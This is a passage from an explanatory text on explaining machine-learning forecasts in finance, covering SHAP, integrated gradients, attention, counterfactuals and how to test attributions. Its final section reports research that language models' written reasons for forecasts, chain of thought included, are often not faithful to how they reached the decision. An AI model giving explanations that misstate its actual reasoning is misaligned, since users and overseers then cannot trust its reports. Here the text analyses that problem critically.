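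One formula that produces the four Tarnbrook forecasts is F = 2 + 3v + 8m + 7vm, where value v and momentum m are both 0 for an average company and 1 for Tarnbrook. The gradient for value is 3 + 7m, which rises steadily from 3 for the average company to 10 for Tarnbrook. Its average is 6.5, the same as the Shapley value. The average gradient for momentum is 11.5, which also matches its Shapley value.

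The two methods agree here because the interaction is a simple product. They differ in an example from Sundararajan and colleagues, in which a function outputs the smaller of two inputs. The inputs are 1 and 3, and the baseline is 0 for both. Along the straight line from the baseline to these values, the first input is always smaller, so integrated gradients give it all the credit. The Shapley rule gives each input half, because neither can raise the output without the other. Sundararajan and colleagues call preferring one answer "somewhat subjective". They had also argued that integrated gradients are the only method of their kind with certain desirable properties, but other researchers found counterexamples. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn have since proved uniqueness under four revised sets of conditions in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023).

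Integrated gradients need 20 to 300 gradient calculations regardless of the number of features, which makes them practical for networks with thousands of inputs. The user has to choose the baseline, and that choice changes what the attributions mean. Comparing Tarnbrook with an average company shows why its forecast is unusual, while comparing it with Tarnbrook a month ago shows why the forecast has changed.

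In an early attempt in finance, *Opening the Black Box of Financial AI with CLEAR-Trade* (Kumar, Taylor and Wong, 2017) also traced a network's output backward, but by a different calculation. The network, trained on three years of data for the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, used 30 days of prices and trading volumes to predict whether the index would rise or fall the next day. CLEAR-Trade colors each of those days green if it pointed toward a rise and red if it pointed toward a fall, with stronger colors for more influential days. The network relied mostly on the last four days when its predictions were correct, but on trading volume and data from nearly three weeks earlier when they were wrong.

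Kumar and colleagues found this pattern intuitive, but they only displayed the colors and did not test whether changing the highlighted days would change the prediction. The network was right 61% of the time on a tenth of the data. Three years contain about 750 trading days, so this was at most about 75 predictions. That is too few to show that the network did better than always predicting a rise, which would be right on slightly more than half of days.

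### Attention weights and share buybacks

Some networks calculate their own weights that look like an explanation. Ao, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Dynamic Forecasting and Temporal Feature Evolution of Stock Repurchases in Listed Companies*, built one to predict which Chinese companies would buy back shares in the following year. The network reads three years of a company's accounts and market data and summarizes each year as a list of numbers. An attention component then scores each summary and converts the scores into weights that sum to 1. For example, scores of 0, 0 and 1 become weights of 0.21, 0.21 and 0.58. The network bases its prediction on the weighted sum of the three summaries.

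Reading off the weights takes no extra computation, because the network has to calculate them anyway. They show which year's summary counted most, but not which feature mattered or whether it made a buyback more likely. Even the year is uncertain in this network, because the component that produces the summaries carries information forward from year to year. The summary for the final year therefore also contains information from the first two.

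The data cover 2014 to 2024 and about 45,000 company-years. For each test year from 2021, Ao and colleagues trained the network only on earlier years. In 2024, the network ranked a company that bought back shares above one that did not 85% of the time, compared with 68% for XGBoost, a popular decision-tree method. The attention weights were nearly equal across the three years for companies that did not buy back shares, but rose sharply in the final year for those that did.

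Ao and colleagues also calculated SHAP values, which were largest for operating cash flow and Tobin's Q (a company's market value relative to the value of its assets). A low Q and high cash flow both raised the predicted probability of a buyback. Q's importance was steady over the three years, while cash flow's rose sharply in the last. They concluded from this that low valuations give managers a long-term motive for buybacks and that a surge of cash triggers them.

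This is a reasonable account of what the network may have learned, but the study presented its explanations without testing them. Even if the explanations are faithful, they describe the patterns the network uses, not the reasons for company boards' decisions.

Ao and colleagues also draw some conclusions that their results don't support. In companies with above-median debt, the debt ratio had the largest average SHAP value, which they describe as debt vetoing buybacks. But they averaged the absolute values, which measure how much debt changed the predictions, not whether it raised or lowered them. They also present one company's predicted probability of 61.9% as about 12.3 times the norm, which implies a norm of 5%. In the test years, between 20% and 36% of companies bought back shares, so the true multiple was between about 1.7 and 3.1.

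### What would have changed the decision

A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the inputs that would have led to a different output. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) gives the example of a bank telling an applicant that it refused a loan because their income was £30,000, and that it would have approved the loan at £45,000. Ideally, the change is as small as possible, so a program searches for the altered input closest to the original that changes the decision. This search can require running the model many times.

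Suppose the fund buys any share with a forecast above 12.5 basis points. Under the formula for Tarnbrook, the forecast would fall to that level if momentum dropped by half and value stayed the same, or if value dropped by three-quarters and momentum stayed the same. The change in momentum is smaller only if a unit of momentum and a unit of value count as equal distances, which someone has to decide. Wachter and colleagues therefore often prefer to give several counterfactuals, chosen partly by what could realistically change.

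A counterfactual can show a loan applicant what to change, such as their income, but an investor cannot change Tarnbrook's momentum. The investor can instead use the counterfactual to monitor how far the facts can move before the "buy" no longer holds. A fund can also use it to give clients a reason without disclosing how its model works. The main danger is that the search for a counterfactual finds a combination of inputs that could never occur. García-García and colleagues give the example of an economy with high inflation, zero interest rates and no unemployment, and recommend restricting the search to combinations that resemble past ones.

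Counterfactual explanations have been rare in finance. Most of the explanations in the 69 papers Yeo and colleagues reviewed described only the actual forecast, and the reviewers had to search specifically for counterfactuals.

### Choosing a method

| Method | What it shows | What it needs | When to choose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley values | How far each feature moved the forecast from the average | Many runs of the model, or a shortcut for its type | The amounts must add up |
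| LIME | The few words or features that matter most near this input | Thousands of runs of any model | Looking for absurd reasons in a text model |
| Integrated gradients | How far each feature moved the forecast from a chosen baseline | The network's weights and up to 300 gradient calculations | The network has very many inputs |
| Attention weights | Which day, year or word counted most | A network with an attention component | A first look, before a proper test |
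| Counterfactuals | What change would alter the decision | A search through altered inputs | Someone will act on the answer |

For a global explanation, analysts often average the absolute SHAP values over many forecasts. *Reasoning Externalization for Faithful Large Language Model Narratives of Stock Return Predictions* (2026) notes that studies of stock returns have mostly done this once, over the full sample or at particular dates, which hides changes in what a model relies on. Permutation importance takes less computation. It shuffles one feature across all companies and measures how much accuracy the model loses, which suits a firm deciding which data to keep paying for. García-García and colleagues cite a comparison on financial time series in which integrated gradients were better at finding when something important had happened, and permutation at finding which variable mattered.

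### Tracing index forecasts to words in the news

Attributing a forecast is more ambitious when its inputs include words. *IKNet* (Kim and Park, 2025) forecasts the next day's closing level of the S&P 500 from price and volume indicators and about 2,500 news articles published between 2015 and 2024, or about one per trading day. It uses two attribution methods in sequence. First, FinBERT, a language model trained on financial text, scores the tone of the day's news, and the gradient of that score identifies the 17 words that affected it most. These words go into the forecasting network, which at first processes each one separately to make its contribution easier to isolate. Kernel SHAP then divides the network's forecast among the words and the indicators.

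Kim and Park show the result for an August 2, 2024 article about a US employment report. The words "tumbled", "plunged", "layoffs", "hurt", "headwinds" and "fell" lowered the forecast, while "boosted", "expansion" and "growth" raised it. Across 2024, some keywords had larger average SHAP values than major price indicators. Kim and Park note that the index fell about 3% on August 5, the next trading day, in line with the negative words.

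The fall in the index suggests that the article's tone was a good guide that day, but it does not show that these words moved the forecast by the amounts shown. The highlighted words were also bound to look sensible, because FinBERT had already selected the words that most affected its classification of tone. Kim and Park tested whether news helps by training one version of the network without keywords and another without indicators. The full network was significantly more accurate than the version without keywords in four of the seven test years. This supports using news as an input but does not test the credit given to any single word. A direct test would be to replace "layoffs" with a neutral word and check how the forecast changes.

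The forecasts were also probably too inaccurate to be worth explaining. The network's typical error in 2024 was 58 index points, against 86 for the best of the six models that Kim and Park compared it with. But none of the six simply forecast no change in the index, which would have given an error of about 43 points, by a rough calculation from the index's volatility that year. So even if the attribution describes the network correctly, it may be of no use to an investor.

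Kernel SHAP is slow when a model has many inputs. *GroupSHAP-Guided Integration of Financial News Keywords and Technical Indicators* (Kim, Kim and Park, 2025) reduces the work by sorting the news into five groups with similar meanings and applying the Shapley formula to each group instead of each single feature. Cutting about 320 inputs to 28 reduced the computing time for each test period from 163 minutes to 25 on one high-end graphics chip.

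A credit for a whole topic might also be easier to read than credits for hundreds of words. But Kim and colleagues do not show the credit for any group, and they leave it to future work to verify that the groups offer interpretable insights. In their accuracy tests, the version with news had smaller errors than the version without it in five of seven years, and larger ones in 2020 and 2023. They report that news cut the average absolute error by 32.2% in 2024, although their figures show a drop from 99.8 to 53.3 points, which is 47%. There is thus evidence that GroupSHAP saves time, but none yet that its explanations are right or useful.

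### Turning an attribution into a formula

Naviglio and Lillo (2026) studied much faster trading and put their explanations to a harder test. In *Explainable Deep Learning for Price-Trade Dynamics*, they used trades in ten US stocks during June 2024, training networks on the first half of the data and testing them on the second. Each network used the price changes and volumes of the last 20 trades to forecast the next price change and the next volume. Volume was positive if a buyer started the trade and negative if a seller did.

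Naviglio and Lillo calculated SHAP values with a version of Deep SHAP and found that the most recent trade mattered most. A purchase raised the forecast for the next price change and a sale lowered it, but the effect leveled off for large trades. The forecast also depended on the last price change. If the last trade had not moved the price, the network predicted that the price would move in the direction of that trade. If it had, this prediction weakened or reversed, perhaps because the market had already absorbed the news.

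Naviglio and Lillo first looked for the same patterns in the raw data. They averaged the actual price changes that followed each kind of trade and found broadly similar shapes, though the network exaggerated some differences. They then wrote the patterns down as a formula that uses only the last trade's volume v and price change r:

next price change = a + b tanh(cv) + sign(v) × [d − e tanh(f|r|)]

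The letters a to f are numbers fitted to each stock, and tanh is an S-shaped curve that levels off at both ends. The second term is the effect of volume, and the third changes sign once the last price change is large enough. On the test data, this formula predicted price changes better than a 20-trade linear model for all ten stocks, and better than the neural network for seven. The formula's R² for Pfizer was 8.5%, compared with 3.7% for the network, but for Apple the network's R² was higher, at 9.5% compared with 8.6%.

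This is good evidence that SHAP led the researchers to real market patterns, at least in ten stocks over one month, but weaker evidence that the SHAP values were faithful to the network. The formula beat the network by a wide margin, so it cannot describe the network completely. The network must also have been doing something else, probably fitting noise. A test of faithfulness would check whether the formula's forecasts match the network's, including the bad ones. The approach also needs a great many trades to learn from and test on, which an investor forecasting monthly returns does not have.

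## Checking whether an attribution is right

SHAP values always add up to the forecast, but so would many other sets of numbers, and an analyst usually has no correct attribution to compare them with. Researchers instead look for particular faults, such as credit for a feature that the model ignores, or a ranking that changes when they train the model again. In financial data, most of these problems come from correlated features, such as six-month and twelve-month momentum.

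### Correlated features

Suppose a model receives two features, x₁ and x₂, and outputs x₁. Both features follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and their correlation is 0.9. For one company, both equal 1, so the model outputs 1. This is 1 more than its average output of 0, and the attribution has to divide that excess across the two features.

Researchers call Shapley values interventional if the software fills in a hidden feature with values from all companies, and conditional if it uses values only from companies that match on the known features. Among companies with x₂ = 1, the average x₁ is 0.9, so the two versions give different expected outputs when only x₂ is known.

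| Features known | Expected output, interventional | Expected output, conditional |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| x₁ | 1 | 1 |
| x₂ | 0 | 0.9 |
| x₁ and x₂ | 1 | 1 |

The interventional version gives x₁ all the credit. In the conditional version, x₁ adds 1 if it comes first and 0.1 if it comes second, so it gets the average, 0.55. The other 0.45 goes to x₂, even though the model never uses it.

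The interventional version measures how the output depends on each feature. The conditional version measures how much an observer learns about the output from being told each feature. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* that the right choice depends on which of these the user wants to know. An analyst can test whether the credit given to x₂ describes the model's computation by changing x₂ alone and running the model again. Here the output stays at 1, so the credit of 0.45 is not faithful to the model.

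Chen and colleagues ran a similar test on a model that predicted defaults on loans from LendingClub. They ranked each applicant's features by the interventional version and by the conditional version, then set up to ten of the top features in each ranking to their average values, one after another. The predicted risk fell much faster with the interventional ranking. An applicant who followed the conditional ranking could waste effort on features that the model barely uses.

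The conditional version did better in their other test, which simulated patients' responses to a drug based on 40 out of 1,000 genes. It recovered more of the 40 because the trained model used only some genes from each correlated group, and the conditional version shared credit with others in the group. This may also be what an investor wants when looking for signals to research, or an auditor who suspects that a lending model uses postcodes as a stand-in for race.

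The interventional version uses unrealistic companies, and this weakness is severe at this correlation. When x₁ is 1 and the software draws x₂ from all companies, x₂ falls below -1 about 16% of the time. Among real companies with x₁ = 1, only about one in 150,000 has an x₂ that low. The unrealistic companies do no harm in a model that ignores x₂, but a neural network has never trained on such companies and could output almost anything for them.

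Researchers disagree about how much this matters. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) notes that Janzing and colleagues recommend the interventional version for almost every use, while Aas and colleagues prefer the conditional one for risk management because of these implausible inputs. *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023) proposes a compromise that changes features as the interventional version does but stays close to combinations found in the data. It is often simpler to report one credit for the correlated group, which in the example is 1 in either version.

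### Choosing the baseline

With an average company as the baseline, value gets 6.5 basis points of Tarnbrook's forecast and momentum gets 11.5. A fund that buys only cheap shares might prefer to compare Tarnbrook with a company that is just as cheap but has average momentum. The model's forecast for that company is 5 basis points, so momentum gets all of the remaining 15 and value gets nothing. Both attributions are correct for the same model.

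Choosing a baseline is harder for text, because deleting a word can leave a sentence that nobody would write. *Shapley in Context* (2026) uses the example "The company reported strong earnings." Its baseline replaces "earnings" with the neutral "financial statement" and leaves out "strong". The credit for "strong" is the average of the two changes in the model's score when the word is added to the sentence with "earnings" and to the sentence with "financial statement".

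Suppose adding "strong" raises the score from 0.1 to 0.8 in the first sentence and from 0 to 0.5 in the second. Then "strong" gets a credit of 0.6 and "earnings" gets 0.2. If the baseline replaced "strong" with "weak" instead of leaving the word out, and the two sentences with "weak" scored -0.7 and -0.5, "strong" would get 1.25 and "earnings" only 0.05.

No experiment can show which baseline is right, because choosing a baseline is part of choosing the question. But an analyst can repeat the attribution with several reasonable baselines and see whether the conclusion holds. If it doesn't, the analyst should at least state on the chart which baseline Tarnbrook is compared with.

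### When methods disagree

*The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022) reports what 25 practitioners count as disagreement between two explanations. They said that two methods disagree if they pick different top features or give a top feature opposite signs, and 18 of them also looked carefully at the order of the features. Different numbers did not concern them, since LIME and SHAP measure different things. Two methods can disagree because they answer different questions, and even when they agree, both may have the same fault. For example, common versions of SHAP and permutation importance both replace the values of some features without adjusting the features correlated with them.

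Researchers can find out which method is wrong by testing the methods on artificial data in which they have set how much each feature matters. Alonso and Carbó (2022) did this for loan defaults in *Accuracy of Explanations of Machine Learning Models for Credit Decisions*. They trained a deep network and the decision-tree method XGBoost on the artificial data, then compared the feature rankings from SHAP and permutation importance with the true ranking. SHAP came closer, particularly for XGBoost, but the accuracy of the explanations could vary considerably with the data and the model. The artificial features were only weakly correlated, so both methods would probably do worse on real financial data.

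A planted answer describes the data, and the model may not have learned it. A faithful attribution would then leave out a true driver and score poorly. Alonso and Carbó reduced this problem by first making sure that their models predicted well. That is much harder with stock returns, where even good models explain less than 1% of the variation. A cleaner test of faithfulness is to plant the answer in the model itself, by using a formula such as "output x₁" as the model and checking whether the method recovers it.

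### Removing a feature and retraining

Another test is to remove the features with the highest attribution scores and see whether the model's accuracy falls. Blanking them out in a trained network gives it inputs unlike its training data, so accuracy may fall for that reason alone. The remove-and-retrain test, one of five measures used in *IG2* (2024), avoids this problem by training a new model without those features.

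Han, Xiao and colleagues (2026) compared this test with SHAP in *Interpretable Factor Decomposition for Decision Intelligence in Large-Scale Financial Markets*. They used XGBoost to predict which of more than 3,000 Chinese stocks would beat the median return in the next month. Given one stock that beat the median and one that did not, the model ranked the first higher 54.7% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

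| Feature group | Share of SHAP credit | Change in score after removal (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Momentum | 27.2% | -0.32 |
| Turnover (how actively the shares trade) | 16.5% | -0.37 |
| Company size | 16.4% | -0.92 |
| Profitability | 14.7% | -0.51 |
| Valuation ratios | 10.7% | +0.09 |
| Volatility | 7.8% | +0.04 |
| Last month's return | 6.5% | -0.15 |

Momentum received the most credit, but when Han and colleagues removed each group in turn, removing momentum had only the fourth-largest effect. They conclude that other features can partly replace momentum and turnover, but not size. This is plausible, but the changes were small and they give no margins of error. With only seven groups, the rank correlation of 0.54 between the two columns could easily have arisen by chance.

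Even a large disagreement with remove-and-retrain would not show that the SHAP values were wrong. If the target equals x₁ exactly, a model trained on both x₁ and x₂ will use x₁ alone. A model retrained without x₁ will use 0.9 times x₂ and still explain 81% of the variation. Removing the only feature the first model used therefore lowers the explained variation by just 19 percentage points, because the second model relies on x₂ instead. Remove-and-retrain shows which data a firm could do without. To test the attribution of one forecast, it is better to keep the same model and change the feature to another realistic value.

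### Retraining with a different seed

Training usually involves some randomness, such as in the network's starting weights, which is controlled by a number called the seed. Two seeds can produce equally accurate models that rely on different features. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) proved in *The Attribution Impossibility* that this limits every method of ranking features. If two features are interchangeable in the data, one seed can produce a model that relies more on the first, and another seed a model that relies more on the second. A faithful ranking has to put a different feature higher for each model, so it changes with the seed. A ranking that stays the same either misdescribes one of the models or ranks the two features as tied.

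Caraker and colleagues then trained 20 XGBoost models on each of 77 public datasets. In 52 of the datasets, more than 10% of the models ranked some pair of correlated features in the opposite order from the rest. On a set of tumor measurements, 37% of all pairs were this unstable with XGBoost and 87% with neural networks. These two figures are probably too high, because the seed also changed the test cases. With fixed test cases, the XGBoost figure fell to 23%.

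This could have serious consequences in lending, because US lenders must tell applicants why they were rejected. In a simulation with five correlated kinds of income, Caraker and colleagues found that 43% of rejected applicants would get a different main reason from at least one of 25 retrained models. Correlation alone does not make the reasons unstable, however. In real loan data, a borrower's age and length of credit history had a correlation of 0.86, but their order of importance was stable because age mattered about three times as much.

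The top of a feature ranking is sometimes reliable even when the middle is not. *SHAP Stability in Credit Risk Management* (2025) retrained a model of credit card defaults 100 times. The customer's credit limit ranked first in 96 of the models and second in the other four, while one feature describing past repayments took 25 different ranks, from 15th to 61st. Neural networks may be less stable even at the top. *A Reliability Study of Explainable AI for Freight Mode Classification* (2026) tested models that predict how companies ship their goods. On average, two retrained copies of a neural network shared fewer than three of their top five features, compared with more than four for two copies of a boosted decision tree model.

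Caraker and colleagues recommend averaging the attributions of at least 25 models and reporting a tie between features whose order is still unclear. For a single forecast, averaging the SHAP values of several models gives exactly the SHAP values of their average forecast. Averaging therefore suits a fund that trades on the average forecast, which it could do with Peng and Wang's networks. If the fund uses only one of the models, the averaged attribution explains a forecast that the fund doesn't use.

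Retraining also matters when an analyst compares market periods. *Reasoning Externalization for Faithful Large Language Model Narratives of Stock Return Predictions* mentions a study of property funds in which the important variables changed between the global financial crisis, the years of low interest rates and the pandemic. Such changes may well be real, but the analyst can't conclude that the market changed if retraining with a different seed alters the attributions as much within one period as they differ between periods. *Explainable Patterns in Cryptocurrency Microstructure* (2026) uses a quicker check, looking for features whose SHAP values change sign between slices of the data.

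Stability is not enough, however. A method that always credited features in alphabetical order would pass every one of these checks.

### Attention weights and random weights

Researchers disagree about whether attention weights have to match what drives the output. Critics have found that replacing a trained network's attention weights with very different ones often leaves the output almost unchanged. Defenders reply that the network did not learn those other weights, and that more than one explanation of an output can be valid.

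The critics could be right about Ao and colleagues' network, which predicts share buybacks by weighting three yearly summaries. If the summaries were identical, any weights that sum to 1 would give the same prediction, and a high weight on the final year would mean nothing. The real summaries overlap but are not identical, so Ao and colleagues could test the weights by setting all three to one-third and checking how much the predictions change.

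Caraker and colleagues also retrained a small language model with five seeds and compared how much attention neighboring words received. The order was unstable in about 14.5% of the pairs. For example, "not" and "bad" changed order in 40% of cases. They call this preliminary evidence because their proof does not cover attention weights.

A broader check works on any attribution method that is supposed to reflect what a network has learned. The analyst replaces the trained weights with random numbers and runs the method again. If the chart hardly changes, it reflects the input or the method itself rather than the training, and the method is not worth using. A method that passes may still be unfaithful. The check would suit Kim and Park's S&P 500 forecaster because FinBERT chooses the keywords in advance. Even a random network would produce a chart of sensible-looking words, so only the size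 and direction of the credits could show whether the network had learned anything.

### A fault in explaining volatility forecasts

In *Realised Volatility Forecasting*, Rahimikia, Zohren and Poon (2021) trained networks to forecast the next day's volatility for 23 US-listed stocks from news headlines alone. Each network has filters that scan the day's headlines for phrases of one to three words. Each filter passes on only its strongest response, and a final layer turns the responses into a forecast.

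Applying SHAP to the whole network would mean switching words on and off. Zhao, Joshi and colleagues at the bank Wells Fargo described a fault in this approach in *SHAP values for Explaining CNN-based Text Classification Models* (2020). If the features are all the words in the vocabulary, SHAP also switches on words that are not in the text. Some of these would change the output a lot, so an absent word can get a high score. For example, the explanation of a headline about a dividend could include the word "bankruptcy".

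They solved this by applying SHAP only to the final layer, whose inputs are the filters' responses, and then tracing each response back to the phrase that caused it. Every phrase in the explanation therefore occurs in the text. If several filters respond to the same phrase, the method adds their credits together. Rahimikia and colleagues adopted this method.

For news about individual companies, the phrases given the most credit were mostly about analysts' ratings and earnings. For general news, they included references to central bankers, politicians and moves in the S&P 500, but also to two Nobel Prize winners, the physician William Kaelin and the astrophysicist Reinhard Genzel. Rahimikia and colleagues take the prize winners' names as a sign that explanation methods make errors.

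The error could just as well be in the network. If deleting Genzel's name from the headlines changes the forecast, the attribution was right and the network had learned to rely on an irrelevant name. A phrase could also get onto the list easily. It counted for a stock if it was in the top five for just one of about 1,600 daily forecasts, and all 23 stocks had the same general news, so one day's headlines could have been enough to put it there.

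### Models that are readable by design

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues that people should make high-stakes decisions with models they can read directly. If a simple explanation matched a black box on every input, a firm could use the explanation instead. Otherwise, the explanation is wrong for some inputs, and the firm may not know which ones. A readable model avoids this problem because it is its own explanation.

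One reply is that readable models may be less accurate. A generalized additive model, for example, gives each feature its own curve and adds up the results, so readers can see each feature's effect. But it leaves out interactions unless someone adds them. Without them, the best such model would miss each of the four Tarnbrook forecasts (2, 5, 10 and 20 basis points) by 1.75 basis points.

The loss can depend on how one measures it. Han and colleagues also tried logistic regression, a much simpler model than XGBoost, on their Chinese stocks. It ranked stocks correctly 54.6% of the time, compared with 54.7% for XGBoost. But a simulated portfolio that bought the top fifth of stocks and bet against the bottom fifth had a Sharpe ratio of 1.34 with logistic regression and 2.23 with XGBoost, before trading costs. Part of this gap may come from how they built the portfolio, because ranking stocks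 only against others in the same industry raised the ratio for logistic regression to 1.98. The test covers only 55 months and leaves out companies that later delisted.

Another reply is that some supposedly readable models are hard to follow. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues cite research suggesting that people can follow only about seven rules, and a decision tree can easily have hundreds. Short formulas are also hard to read when their inputs are correlated. If x₁ and x₂ have a correlation of 0.99, the formula 3x₁ − 2x₂ gives much the same forecasts as x₁ alone. A reader would see that x₂ lowers the forecast, although companies with a high x₂ nearly always have high forecasts.

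A firm can rarely prove that a black box earns more when forecasting returns, so it still seems sensible to start with a readable model. People can then at least catch obvious mistakes before they lose the firm money. Where a black box is clearly more accurate, as it may be with text or very fast trading, the firm will have to rely on attributions and test them.

### What a correct attribution leaves out

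Even a perfectly faithful attribution explains only how the model makes its forecasts, not how the market behaves. In the Chinese study, valuation ratios received 10.7% of the credit, but the model ranked stocks slightly better without them. SHAP values for a forecast show how much the ratios changed it, but not whether they improved it. *From Economic Explanation to Performance Improvement in Machine-Learning Portfolios* (2026) therefore traces each feature's contribution from the forecast through the portfolio's holdings and trading to its Sharpe ratio.

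A feature can also improve forecasts without affecting prices. Suppose x₁ drives returns, but the data contain only x₂, which is correlated with x₁. The model will rely on x₂, and a faithful attribution will give it weight, although changing x₂ would do nothing to returns. For this kind of reason, Rahimikia and colleagues describe their results as predictive, not causal. Headlines about price targets may come before volatile days because analysts and traders are reacting to the same earnings report.

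## Getting a language model to give reasons with its forecast

An attribution gives the portfolio manager a list of numbers to interpret, whereas a language model can supply a written explanation. The model can write its reasons before its forecast, write them after it, or put into words an attribution of another model's forecast. The text can be the same in all three cases, but it would have to meet a different condition in each to be faithful.

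### One note, three origins

Suppose a fund's software shows this note: "Buy Tarnbrook. The shares have risen strongly over the past year and are still cheap relative to the company's profits." The software can display the recommendation first even if the model wrote the reasons first.

Reasons that a language model writes before its verdict are called a chain of thought. Each word can depend on everything written before it, so the sentence about rising shares may have helped to produce "buy". But the model also has the filings and prices in its input, and could have based the verdict directly on those, regardless of the reasons it wrote. According to the survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), research indicates that such reasoning is often not faithful to the model's inner computation or final decision.

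If the model gave its verdict before its reasons, as GPT-4 did for Humana, the reasons cannot have influenced the verdict, though they may still describe the computation that produced it. The model writes the reasons as a continuation of text that already contains "buy", so any good argument for buying is a natural continuation.

In the remaining case, the language model had no part in the forecast. A network made it, the Shapley rule credited 11.5 basis points of it to momentum and 6.5 to value, and the language model described this split in a note. The note is faithful if it matches the attribution and the attribution is faithful to the network. The note is easy to check against the numbers. If it said that the shares had risen "because orders are recovering", the language model would have made that up, since orders are not among the network's inputs. But even an accurate note repeats every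 fault in the attribution, and readers may respond to it differently than they would to the chart.

| Origin of the note | What it could be faithful to | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Reasons, then verdict | The step from the written reasons to the verdict | The model would have written "buy" after other reasons too |
| Verdict, then reasons | The computation behind the verdict | The reasons suit the verdict but had no part in it |
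| Write-up of an attribution | The other model's forecast | The write-up or the attribution is wrong |

### Learning to explain from tweets

A developer training a model to explain forecasts would ideally have thousands of price moves with explanations written by experts, but those explanations would be very expensive. In *Learning to Generate Explainable Stock Predictions using Self-Reflective Large Language Models*, Koa, Ma and colleagues (2024) had language models write the examples instead. Their system, SEP, is an early complete design named for its three steps: summarize, explain, predict.

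The data are tweets from 2020 to 2022 about 55 large stocks, five from each of 11 industries. Each stock had an average of 469 tweets a day. Software grouped similar tweets and kept one from each group, which left about 16 a day. In the first step, a language model turns each day's tweets into a list of facts, such as that Apple's market value has fallen below $1 trillion.

In the second step, a language model reads five days of facts and predicts whether the share price will rise or fall the next day. It is instructed to give the direction first and then a short paragraph of explanation. If the direction is wrong, the model is told so in another prompt and instructed to diagnose the failure and plan how to avoid it. The model then tries again with this reflection in its prompt. After three rounds, the number of correct responses had grown by 43%.

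The last step uses these responses to train a smaller language model, Vicuna-7b. Vicuna first learns to imitate the responses that were right at the first attempt. A separate reward model then learns to score correct responses above the wrong ones they replaced. Finally, in reinforcement learning, Vicuna writes new responses, the reward model scores them, and training makes responses like the high-scoring ones more likely. To forecast a new day, Vicuna writes four responses and the system keeps the highest-scoring one.

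Koa and colleagues compared SEP with other language models and with conventional networks given the same tweets. They trained the version for each industry's leading stock on explanations from GPT-3.5, and used explanations from a weaker model for the other stocks.

| Model | Correct direction, 11 leading stocks | Correct direction, other 44 stocks |
|---|---|---|
| SEP | 51.4% | 47.6% |
| Best conventional network | 50.2% | 50.8% |
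| FinGPT-Forecaster, a language model tuned for finance | 47.6% | 45.8% |
| Vicuna without SEP training | 40.9% | 39.7% |
| GPT-3.5 | 20.8% | 17.6% |

Guessing would get about half of the directions right. The language models could score far lower because Koa and colleagues counted answers such as "mixed" as wrong, and GPT-3.5 often gave such answers. Much of what SEP learned may therefore have been to give a definite answer. A fifth of the data was used for testing. With 11 stocks and 757 trading days, that is at most about 1,700 cases, so SEP's accuracy of 51.4% is only about one standard error above guessing. SEP got 54.4% right on days when the tweets contained useful facts, but there were fewer of those cases.

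A version of SEP trained to output only the direction scored 40.8%, and one also trained to write explanations, but without reinforcement learning, scored 44.1%. Koa and colleagues suggest that the explanations draw out a reasoning process, but the model writes each explanation after giving the direction, so the explanation cannot have helped the answer it accompanies. Training on explanations may have changed the network usefully, or may just have made it answer "mixed" less often.

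GPT-4 scored the quality of each explanation from 1 to 7 on ten criteria that Koa and colleagues had drawn up with ChatGPT's help. SEP scored highest on all ten, mostly by small margins. For example, it scored 6.44 for clarity, against 6.33 for untrained Vicuna, and 6.01 for consistency with the information, against 5.65. None of the criteria measures whether the explanation reports what led to the forecast. Koa and colleagues note that all the models gave good explanations even when the forecast was wrong, as one would expect if the scores measure plausibility.

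### Next week's news as an explanation

Yu, Chen and Lu (2023), in *Harnessing LLMs for Temporal Data*, simply prompted GPT-4 to forecast weekly returns for the stocks in the NASDAQ-100, an index of large companies, over 52 weeks from June 2022. Each prompt contained a company profile, summaries of recent weekly news, past returns and examples from three similar companies. GPT-4 had to predict a summary of the coming week's news, which served as the explanation, and then choose one of 12 ranges for the stock's return, such as a rise of 1% to 2%.

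GPT-4 predicted that Apple's shares would rise by 1% to 2% in the first week of May 2023, amid good reactions to a new headset and hopes of strong earnings. Apple reported better earnings than expected, and its shares rose by 2% to 3%. Yu and colleagues scored such explanations by how much their wording overlapped with a summary of the news that followed. On a scale from 0 to 1, GPT-4's best weekly summaries scored 0.24 for shared words and 0.05 for shared word pairs.

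This score measures how well GPT-4 guessed the news, not whether the guess led to its return forecast. A rationale would score badly if it correctly stated that GPT-4 forecast a rise because the shares rose last month.

GPT-4 got the direction right in 66.5% of weeks when told to reason step by step, and in 65.8% without that instruction. A decision-tree method that used prices and company data but no news was right in 60.8%. All of these are far above the roughly 52% that the best return models imply for monthly forecasts, and the way the data was selected may be part of the reason. Yu and colleagues took their list of companies from June 2023, the end of the test year, so it omits any that had left the index by then. They also collected old news with a Google search, which may favor stories that later proved important. Memorized prices seem a less likely cause, because GPT-4's training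 text ended in September 2021, before the test year.

Developers have since turned to reinforcement learning, often with separate rewards for the forecast and the reasoning, but training on both can be difficult. *Trading-R1* (2025) describes an early version of its model that learned from both rewards at once. Training became unstable, and the model produced neither reliable decisions nor coherent investment arguments.

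### Training the decision and the explanation together

The most complete recent design, LEXMA, comes from lending. In *LLMs for Explainable Business Decision-Making*, Cheng, Wang and Ghose (2026) used it to train a small language model, Qwen3-4B, to approve or deny US mortgage applications and explain its decisions. The model writes private reasoning, then a short explanation for the reader, then the decision. The explanation comes before the decision so that the decision can depend on it.

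The model first imitates 30,000 responses written by GPT-5. It then writes several complete responses to each application. A response scores 1 if its decision matches the lender's and 0 otherwise, and training makes the higher-scoring responses in each group more likely. A final stage trains only the tone of notes to applicants. It rewards notes that someone with eight years of schooling could read, as estimated from word and sentence length, and notes with many polite phrases such as "thank you".

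None of these rewards measures whether the explanation matches how the model reached its decision. Cheng and colleagues argue that rewarding a correct decision still improves the explanation, because the model writes the explanation before the decision and training adjusts the whole response.

Training raised the accuracy of the model's decisions from 62.7% to 84.5% with the prompt for loan officers. GPT-5 scored 63.9% and XGBoost 87.5%. Lenders had approved about three-quarters of the applications, so approving everyone would have scored about 75%.

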